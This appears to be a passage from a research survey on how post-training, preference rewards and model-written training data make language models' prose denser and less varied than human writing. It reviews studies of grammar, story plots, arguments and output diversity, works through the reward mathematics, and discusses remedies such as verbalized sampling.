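The three Olmo models offer the best evidence about causes. The effects grew from the base model to the instruct model and again to the reasoning model, which showed effects as large as those of the frontier models despite having only seven billion parameters. The three are versions of one model at different stages of training, so model-written text in the pretraining data can't explain the differences between them. Something in post-training must have caused those differences, though the post-training examples may also be model-written.

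### A length penalty that changes grammar

Clark and colleagues propose that dense wording is a side effect of training for mathematics, code and reasoning. Human language has to be easy enough for a listener to follow, but verifiable-reward training doesn't require this of a model. The model has a limited amount of text to work with, so packing more information into each token helps it. Preference training is a less likely cause of dense wording, because it tends to reward longer answers.

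To test the idea, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Given "he", "mail", "the kids" and "a book", both "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are correct, but the first is one token shorter. The reward for a sentence was

$$R = c f - \lambda L$$

where $c$ is 1 if the sentence is correct and 0 if not, $f$ is 1 if it has the right format and 0 if not, $L$ is its length in tokens, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. In half of the runs, a further term of strength $\beta$ discouraged the model from drifting away from its original probabilities. If two correct sentences differ by $\Delta$ tokens, training with this restraint should ideally end at

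$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{short})}{P_{\text{new}}(\text{long})} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(\text{short})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{long})}\,e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$$

The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.04 and tried penalties of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. By this formula, a model that initially chose equally often between two sentences differing in length by one token would end up choosing the shorter one 56%, 68% or 92% of the time. Without the restraint, even a tiny penalty keeps pushing the model towards the shorter sentence until training ends.

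The model's preference for shorter sentences rose gradually with the penalty when the restraint was in place. Without the restraint, every penalty made the model leave out an optional "that" more than 98% of the time. People are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

This preference spread to some constructions that the training had not included, and the model began to drop "that" in phrases like "sure that the door was locked" and "so that we could follow along". It spread much less to unrelated constructions. Of the four tested, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only without the restraint. The model didn't start to prefer active sentences to longer passive ones, or "to" to "in order to", and it already nearly always wrote "all the cookies" instead of "all of the cookies".

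Clark and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write tersely. Outsiders can't study frontier models during post-training, so the experiment doesn't establish that those models acquired their wording this way. The shorter constructions in the experiment, such as "the book the professor wrote" with "that" omitted, are also normal English and much less unusual than "calendar it".

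If the explanation is right, recursive training isn't needed to account for tiring prose. The explanation says less about other complaints, such as checklists in casual conversation, and a model that writes dense sentences can still write far too many of them.

### Grammar before and after post-training

An earlier study, *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024), found that post-training makes a model's style less human. The researchers took 12,000 human texts, including news, fiction, academic writing and transcripts of speech, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second human passage on 66 features of vocabulary and grammar that linguists use to tell genres apart.

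GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human writers. One of its sentences contains two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often. It overused some individual words far more, such as "tapestry", which was 155 times as common as in the human texts and appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's passages, whatever the genre. The models wrote in this dense, noun-heavy style even when continuing informal speech.

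The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 before and after instruction tuning. The base models used most features at rates close to human rates, while the tuned models differed much more. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones. The task was to continue a text, which somewhat favours base models because pretraining teaches this.

Post-training is the more likely source of this chatbot style, because the base models didn't share it, as they should have if model-written web pages had already spoiled the pretraining data. But Llama 3 dates from 2024, when such pages were still fairly rare, and a base model trained on a 2026 crawl might sound more like a chatbot.

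### Different models, similar answers

The studies of grammar compare individual texts with human writing, while other studies measure how much a set of answers varies. *Artificial Hivemind* tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests selected from real conversations with a chatbot. Each model answered every request 50 times, and the paper reports results for 25 of the models in detail.

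Answers were compared by the similarity of their embeddings. Within a single model, the average similarity of the 50 answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some wording matched exactly. For example, when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

The lower end of the range between models is unremarkable, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same request typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. They also questioned another of the paper's measures, which takes the 50 most similar answers to each request and counts how many of the 25 models wrote them. The count would be one if the models' answers were completely separate and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. The average was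 about eight, so the models' answers overlap, but each model still has a recognisable style.

Neither paper compares the models with people. The metaphor of time as a river is thousands of years old, so people might favour it heavily too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

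*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that language models differed very little from one another in grammar, whereas 12 *New York Times* writers differed from one another more than a typical writer differed from a model. The paper suggests that a model's grammar is a kind of average of human grammar. A single piece of model text therefore seems normal, but a collection from several models varies less in grammar than a collection from several people.

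*Artificial Hivemind* mentions shared data and contamination from synthetic data as possible causes of the similarity between models' outputs, but tests neither. Recursive training could cause this similarity if the models were trained on text from the same source, such as one popular chatbot, but similar preference rewards could also cause it.

### Plots and arguments

Two studies from 2026 compare longer texts written by people and models. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) started from 10,272 published short stories. One model inferred a writing prompt from each story, and five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each wrote a story from that prompt. The resulting dataset has 61,608 stories, averaging nearly 5,000 words.

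The researchers studied how authors construct a story, not how they word it. GPT-5.1 compared a sample of the stories and proposed 304 features, such as how often the plot jumps in time, and Gemini 3 Flash recorded them for every story. Even without the features related to style, a classifier scored 93.2% at telling human stories from model-written ones.

| Share of stories in which | Human | Models |
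|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Emotion appears mainly as a physical sensation | 38% | 81% |

Editing clichés and overwrought prose out of a set of Gemini stories lowered the classifier's score only from 95.5% to 93.9%. This suggests that asking a model to avoid words like "tapestry" would not remove the underlying sameness.

Human stories were more spread out and more often unusual. They made up a sixth of the collection, but the human story was the most unusual of the six written from each prompt 57.8% of the time. Some of this difference is expected, because the human stories came from many authors and each model is in effect a single author. Still, the five models, each from a different company, were closer to one another than any of them was to the human stories. Russell and colleagues also found that the models' stories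 largely occupied a region of their own, whereas they would fall within the human range if models had only lost the unusual plots.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared 1,039 opinion essays by people, drawn from 195 debates in the *New York Times*, with five models' answers to the same questions. A model judged which essays made substantially the same main argument. Of the human arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. In longer essays from the *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%.

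One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep the habits that prevent disease but stop trying to make everything sterile. Only two of the nine human writers argued this. One of the others pointed out that ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, and another wrote about religious purification.

Even when essays shared a main argument, 41.0% of the humans' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People more often cited a particular case or measure, such as Hurricane Sandy or protected bicycle lanes, while models more often appealed to unnamed research or a general principle.

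The human figures may overstate how varied people usually are. The *New York Times* invited its contributors, and the editor of a debate has good reason to choose people who disagree. Nine members of the public answering the same question might repeat one another more. But the gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

### Changes from version to version

Most of these studies examine models at a single point in time. The ones on news grammar, similarity, stories and arguments can show that models vary less than people do, but not that models are becoming less varied. Reinhart and colleagues compare stages of training, not successive releases. The recursive explanation predicts a decline over time, and the few studies that compare versions mostly don't find one.

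The largest is *What and Whose Knowledge?* by Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), which tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. The researchers asked each model about 155 topics in 200 ways, split the responses into 70 million individual claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. If a share $p_i$ of a model's claims falls into group $i$, its diversity score is

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

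A model that spread its claims evenly over 50 groups would score 50, and one that made the same claim every time would score 1. The researchers also adjusted the scores because a small sample misses more of a varied model's rare claims.

One study measured the diversity of factual claims in model output and found that it generally rose over time in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, though not in Qwen. This is hard to reconcile with a steady decline, since model-written text was spreading across the web in those years. But every model's claims were still less varied than those in a small set of web pages from a Google search, and larger models tended to be less varied than smaller ones. A model could also cover more facts while phrasing them all the same way, so these results don't show whether wording became more varied.

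Newer versions of ChatGPT have also become less like people in their vocabulary, which has unexpectedly grown more varied. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compared essays by 240 people with 30 essays from each of four versions of ChatGPT, all answering the same question. The models' vocabulary was more varied than the people's on all six measures. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a similar share of different words in each 50-word stretch, GPT-4.5 had a higher share, and o4-mini had the highest.

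These scores are for single essays, so 30 essays with rich vocabulary could still make the same points in the same order. The scores are also a poor guide to how human a model seems. GPT-4.5 was one of the two versions furthest from human writers, yet it did best in the Turing test.

Clark and colleagues made one comparison between successive releases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 measures of difficult wording across the three settings. The difference was clear on eight of them, where the margins of error didn't overlap. The paper doesn't establish what Anthropic changed, but a drop this large in one release means the problem isn't simply accumulating with each generation.

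*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* found a decline in news text, but its comparison can't separate change over time from the effect of instruction tuning.

### Rare wording from a narrow range

Clark and colleagues found that models use rare word pairs, whereas simple loss of the tail predicts common wording. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use a larger vocabulary of both words and phrases than models do. In its larger collections, the models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times and the human writers 870 times. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns how often people use a phrase, and the second concerns how often a model repeats itself. A model can repeat a phrase that people rarely use, as Opus 5 did when it used its unusual word pair from the "verified red" sentence four times in a single coding session.

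The mathematics of perplexity shows how both can be true. Let $p$ be the distribution of a model's phrases and $q$ the distribution of human phrases. The average surprise of the model's text, judged against human writing, is

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

$H(p)$ is the model's entropy, which measures the variety of its text, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far that text is from human text. Perplexity is the exponential of the sum of the two. If $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ grows faster than $H(p)$ falls, perplexity rises even as the text becomes more repetitive.

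Suppose people end their messages in about 100 equally common ways, plus one rare way that occurs once in 1,000 messages. Human endings then have a perplexity of about 100. A model that always uses the rare ending has no variety, but its endings have a perplexity of 1,000. If it always used one of the common endings, its perplexity would be about 100, the same as for people.

Rare word pairs are therefore good evidence against the simplest version of the recursive explanation, in which models lose unusual phrases and otherwise stay the same. They don't rule out narrowing, or fully rule out recursive training. Late generations in the small experiments also produced very improbable text, such as the passage about jackrabbits with coloured tails, and Clark and colleagues' measures would probably count much of it as rare wording.

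Advanced collapse of that kind is still an unlikely explanation for how current chatbots write. The improbable text in those experiments was mostly nonsense, and the models that produced it had become worse at predicting human language. "Calendar it" is odd but understandable, and the models that write this way solve much harder problems than their predecessors.

The similarity across answers fits narrowing better, but recursive training, a shared teacher and similar rewards could all produce it. Asking for variety partly tests whether training has erased the rare ideas, since no prompt could bring back ideas that were completely gone. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in ways meant to discourage clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of different ideas rose only slightly, and the increase could have been due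 to chance.

Kim and colleagues found a similar partial recovery. When they asked for essays that differed as much as possible, between 45% and 82% of a model's main arguments were unique, but a typical model still covered only about half of the arguments people made. Together, the five models covered 98.1% of the arguments that several writers shared and 67.8% of those that only one writer made. The missing arguments were mostly the rare ones, as expected from narrowing, but by definition no other human writer in the same debate made those arguments either.

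## Experiments on preference training as a cause of narrower language

One round of preference training can make a model's replies less varied, even if no earlier model wrote any of the text it learned from. Researchers can explain this effect with the standard mathematics of the method. They can also observe it by comparing copies of the same model from each stage of training, which a few developers publish.

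### How a reward concentrates probability

Preference training has to raise the reward of a model's replies without moving the model too far from where it started. Suppose the starting model answers prompt $x$ with reply $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and that reply earns a reward of $r(x,y)$. The goal is to find new probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

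where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The solution has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To get the new probabilities, multiply each old one by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale the results to add up to 1.

The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.2 higher. That reply ends up 1.2 times as likely as the other if $\beta$ is 1, and 7.4 times as likely if $\beta$ is 0.1. Direct preference optimization has the same ideal end point, though real training only approximates it.

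This concentration is useful when one reply is better than the rest. But in conversation, many replies are often about equally good, and rewarding some of them for reasons other than quality reduces variety without making the replies better.

### A bias towards familiar text

Raters may favour familiar wording even when the alternatives are just as good, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue. They point to psychological research in which people liked things more after seeing them often and judged easily read text to be more truthful. They call the tendency typicality bias. To model it, they treat a text as familiar if a base model gives it a high probability, and add a term to the reward:

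$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $q(x,y)$ is the real quality of the reply and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the earlier solution gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good replies, the last factor is the same for all, so training raises the old probabilities to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ and rescales them. Suppose three such replies have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, so the power is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The rarest reply has lost three-quarters of its probability, although it is as good as the others. Sampling whole replies from the old model at a temperature of one-third would have the same effect, but training changes the model itself. Hiring more raters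 doesn't prevent this if they share the bias.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness scores. The reply that a base model found more probable tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A reply one standard deviation more probable than its rival had a 17 to 19 percentage point higher predicted chance of being rated more helpful than a reply one standard deviation less probable than its rival. In four other preference datasets, the preferred reply was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time.

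However, even when two responses are equally correct, the one with more familiar phrasing may be clearer, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the four other datasets, so that result is not evidence about human preferences.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the theory uses the log-probability of a whole reply but the estimates of $\alpha$ use the average per token. For a reply of 100 tokens, an estimate of 0.57 per token corresponds to only 0.0057 for the whole reply. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the power is then about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and the probabilities of the three replies in the example would barely change, becoming 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19. But long replies can differ far more in probability than these. If the tokens of one 100-token reply are on average one and a half times as probable as those of another, a power of 1.06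 still multiplies the first reply's relative odds by about ten.

### From a slight preference to an overused word

Preference training could also explain why chatbots overuse particular words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020 to a small Llama base model and its post-trained version, Instruct. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and Instruct used it 51.4 times. The rate for "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more than the human authors had.

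The two models differ in more than preference training, so Juzek and Ward tested whether raters like these words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, to resemble the raters technology companies often hire. After they excluded careless participants, the rest preferred the abstract with more of the overused words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons.

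Training can magnify a preference this small. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a text that wins 52.4% of comparisons becomes 2.6 times as likely relative to its rival. That increase is much smaller than the eightyfold rise of "nuanced", and raters may not like that word. They chose the word-rich abstract 54.5% of the time when it didn't contain "nuanced" but only 46.6% when it did.

The preference is less certain than the paper suggests. A regression that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts also puts it at 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The paper reports this as highly significant, but it tests whether the figure differs from zero instead of from 50%, which is within the margin of error. The comparison of the two Llama models is strong evidence that post-training causes the overuse, but the rating experiment is weak evidence that raters' taste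 is the reason.

### A preference for less human-like replies

Cheng and colleagues found that users tend to prefer replies with a less human-like tone, so preference training could also change how a model converses by making its tone less human-like. The differences are small. The largest was in a dataset with many questions about values and controversial subjects, where the preferred replies were about 4% less human-like by their measure. For greetings, the preferred replies were 3% more human-like, but that difference was not statistically significant. People may want more warmth in small talk than in answers about politics.

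Cheng and colleagues also trained a Llama model on 500 pairs of replies in which the preferred reply was less human-like, and its tone became less human-like, as intended. For comparison, they trained another copy on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs, and its tone also became less human-like. So ordinary preference data can make a model sound less like a person even when that isn't the goal.

Annotators then compared replies from the deliberately changed model and the original. They preferred the changed model's replies 40% of the time and the original's 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some found the original friendlier and more engaging, but one objected to a machine apologising when it can't feel sorry.

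The overall effect of post-training on tone is less clear. Chatbot replies scored as more human-like than ordinary web text but less human-like than people's answers to the same prompts. Cheng and colleagues attribute the first difference to post-training. Supervised fine-tuning may teach a model to sound like a friendly assistant, and preference training may then partly undo this.

### Base models and their trained versions

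Kirk and colleagues provided early evidence in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the loss occurred both among replies to one prompt and between replies to different prompts. The second kind matters more to a single user, who rarely asks the same question many times but may notice that answers to different questions sound alike.

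In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each on tasks in which a predictable model does badly. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly tended to answer 7. Their answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread than the base models' were. The base models also chose 7 most often, so post-training exaggerated an existing bias, as the formula with a power above 1 predicts.

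In rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game, each model faced an opponent that knew the probabilities of the model's next move and countered the most likely one. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter models. The trained versions come from Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
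| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| After preference training | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| After verifiable-reward training | −33.6 | −33.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both made the models more predictable, while the last stage had little effect. These games involve no conversation, but unpredictability is plainly the right behaviour in them, so a drop in variety can't be a side effect of better answers.

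Poetry is closer to ordinary writing. West and Potts held four small contests, each with five poems from the base model and five from each of two trained models. People judged a base-model poem the most original in all four contests, but they found a trained model's poem the most pleasant in all four and preferred one overall in three. Overall preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so training on such preferences would probably favor pleasant poems over original ones.

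### The stage at which variety disappears

If typicality bias were the main cause, most of the loss of variety should occur in preference training. Karouzos and colleagues ran the clearest test of this, using 13 versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Each version generated 16 replies to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics and questions about values. They measured variety as the average distance between sentence embeddings.

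The Think model learned to reason before answering, and the Instruct model learned to answer directly. A third group, RL-Zero, skipped both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The table shows how each stage changed variety, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Verifiable-reward training | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
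| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Most of the loss of variety came before preference training. Think's fine-tuning examples all came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, whereas Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that a narrow set of teacher models causes the steepest drop, and that preference training then removes more from whichever model still has variety to lose.

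The RL-Zero result suggests that training on checkable answers hardly narrows a model by itself, though it can on particular tasks. On one set of school mathematics problems, the final stage reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's, because the reward favoured the most common correct method. Turning off Think's written reasoning didn't restore variety, so the reasoning format didn't cause the loss.

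Some of the loss of variety was beneficial. On a coding test, more than 90% of the reduction in variety came from eliminating wrong programs, and the rest was narrowing among correct ones. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the reduction was narrowing among correct answers. In story writing, the 16 stories were as varied as about seven completely different ones before training and fewer than three afterwards. But when GPT-4.1-mini compared the stories, it chose the trained models' over the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero's stories stayed varied, and GPT-4.1-mini chose them in only about half of their comparisons.

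On the same story task, Think's vocabulary became much more varied than the base model's, even though its plots became more alike. This fits the earlier finding that released models use unusual wording to express a narrow range of ideas.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked Tülu 3 for poems. Variety fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Preference training nearly halved the remaining variety, but supervised fine-tuning caused about 70% of the total loss. Typicality bias in preference data can't directly explain that part.

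*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) also suggests that supervised fine-tuning makes language more predictable. The study used an unrelated base model to measure how surprising the text was in 1,389 very short stories, written by two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at different stages of training. Surprise per token fell by 9.2% for OLMo-2 and 24.9% for Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training didn't reduce it further. But preference training did make the stories still more familiar to each family's own fully trained model. It seems to have made the stories more typical of their family without making them more predictable to the unrelated model.

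Other researchers trace the loss of variety to a later stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu which found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimization reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) helps explain the disagreement by showing that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either too narrow or too varied, depending on the model and the data. The content of the training examples may therefore matter more than the stage in which they are used.

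### The keeper of the lighthouse

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found that models from different companies repeat the same details in their stories. Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using requests as simple as "Write a story." Eleven words, including "Elias", "Elara" and "clockmaker", were so common that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of them, and about half of the stories featured a lighthouse.

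Olmo's training data is public, so the researchers could look for the source. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Published novels | Olmo 3's pretraining fiction | Olmo 3's post-training fiction | The four models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

Pretraining text can't account for the habit. The eleven words are more common in post-training fiction, but even there only about 4% of 78,958 stories contain any of them. The share rises from 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

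Training must have amplified the habit. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but didn't test, that training steers models away from stories with copyrighted characters or adult content, which are common in the data, leaving harmless ones about lighthouse keepers. Many of the other stories are fan fiction and presumably answer more specific requests, so lighthouses may be much more common among the examples that answer just "Write a story." If so, training would have needed to amplify the habit less than the overall 4% implies.

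The frequency of the name "Elara" also suggests that model-written text contributed. The name is almost absent from a collection of 2,700 novels but occurs 108 times per million words in the post-training fiction, so it more likely came from an earlier model than from human novelists. Like the goblins in ChatGPT, the name may have entered one model's training through another model's output, and rewards may then have made it more common.

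### Voice and the supply of good writing

Some writers on AI, including the post-training researcher Nathan Lambert, argue that post-training suppresses a model's voice and that there is too little suitable data for training models to write well. The poetry contests and the fall in variety among Olmo's stories support the first claim. Post-training also seems to suppress this voice rather than remove it, because GPT-4.5 could still pass as a person when its instructions gave it a persona. But a base model has no single voice. It can continue text in many people's styles, and post-training makes one style the default.

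It is harder to judge whether suitable data is lacking. Olmo's post-training data has plenty of stories, but about three-quarters of them derive from a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and much of the rest also appears to come from models. The shortage may therefore be of good human-written answers to requests, the form that post-training needs. None of these studies replaced the model-written stories with excellent human ones to see whether the trained model wrote better.

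Training a model on more good human writing might not be enough, because preference training could then remove much of the distinctiveness the model learned from it. In the poetry contests, people's overall preference had almost no relation to originality.

### Getting variety back

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which requires no retraining. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. According to the paper, a model that always gives its most typical joke will also give its most typical list, and a typical list contains several different jokes.

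In creative writing, the method produced results 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from asking for one item at a time. With the fully preference-trained Tülu model, it kept 66.8% of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8% for ordinary prompts. The researchers also asked people to rate how different two outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | List of five | List with probabilities |
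|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for many answers. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, however, found that simple changes to prompts or sampling were not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code.

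In one conversation test, models played someone whom another speaker was trying to persuade to donate to charity. With verbalized sampling, the simulated donations were closer to those of real participants and the wording was more varied, but the replies were still harder to read than people's.

Raising the temperature is not a workable shortcut in the three-reply example. A temperature of 3 would exactly undo a power of 3 if the software could apply it to whole replies, but the software applies it to each token, and a setting that high produces nonsense.

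Developers can also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods:

- DivPO keeps good but rare replies when it selects preference data.
- Spectrum Tuning trains on a range of valid outputs.
- Chung and colleagues give unusual answers more weight.
- CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

In the formula, a bonus of the right size for unfamiliar text would cancel the $\alpha$ term. The reward still has to include usefulness, because nonsense is unfamiliar too. These methods show that narrowing results partly from the choice of objective.

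### Separating preference training from synthetic data

The two explanations overlap because models often write the examples and make the judgments used in post-training. Two models wrote all of Think's fine-tuning examples, and GPT models wrote some of Instruct's and judged some of its preference pairs. When variety falls during supervised fine-tuning on such data, the immediate cause is distillation from teachers whose language is narrow, but preference training may have narrowed the teachers' language in the first place.

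Two weak rounds of preference training can produce the same final probabilities as one strong round, so no one can tell which happened from the finished model alone. Suppose raters have the same sense of what is familiar in every generation, and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$. One round of preference training then squares the original probabilities. If the next generation copies the result perfectly and goes through another round, the power becomes 3. A single generation with a bias twice as strong gives the same probabilities, which are 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 in the three-reply example.

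Model judges could add to the problem if training made them favor predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with the same models that had written the stories, and detected no shift toward predictable text when they asked which story was better. They estimate that training could have raised a judge's chance of picking the more predictable story by at most about 5 percentage points. But when asked which story was more creative, one trained judge chose a scrambled version of a story over the original 87% of the time. Both models have only seven billion parameters, so larger judges may do better.

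A direct experiment would start from one base model whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT. Researchers would fine-tune some copies on answers written by people and others on model-written answers to the same prompts, matched for length and quality. They would then give half of each group preference training with human raters. If the copies trained on human answers narrowed only after preference training, the loss would not require synthetic data. If the copies trained on model-written answers narrowed without preference training, synthetic data would be enough to cause it. An ordinary chatbot's answers would carry the effects of its own preference training, so the model-written answers should come from a model that has had none.

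A test of recursion would have each finished model write the fine-tuning answers for the next, with and without preference training in each generation. People would hold multi-turn conversations with every version, without knowing which was which, and rate how natural the conversations were.

The Olmo study comes closest to this design because it compares similar training recipes with different data. But it has no version trained on human-written answers, and Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned model instead of the base model. The chains of small models with trained personalities also come close, since traits mostly persisted or faded under imitation but often grew under repeated preference training. However, those experiments tracked chosen traits, not the general variety of conversation. Comparisons of Olmo 3's training stages also can't show how much variety the base model had already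 lost from synthetic text, because every version has the same pretraining.
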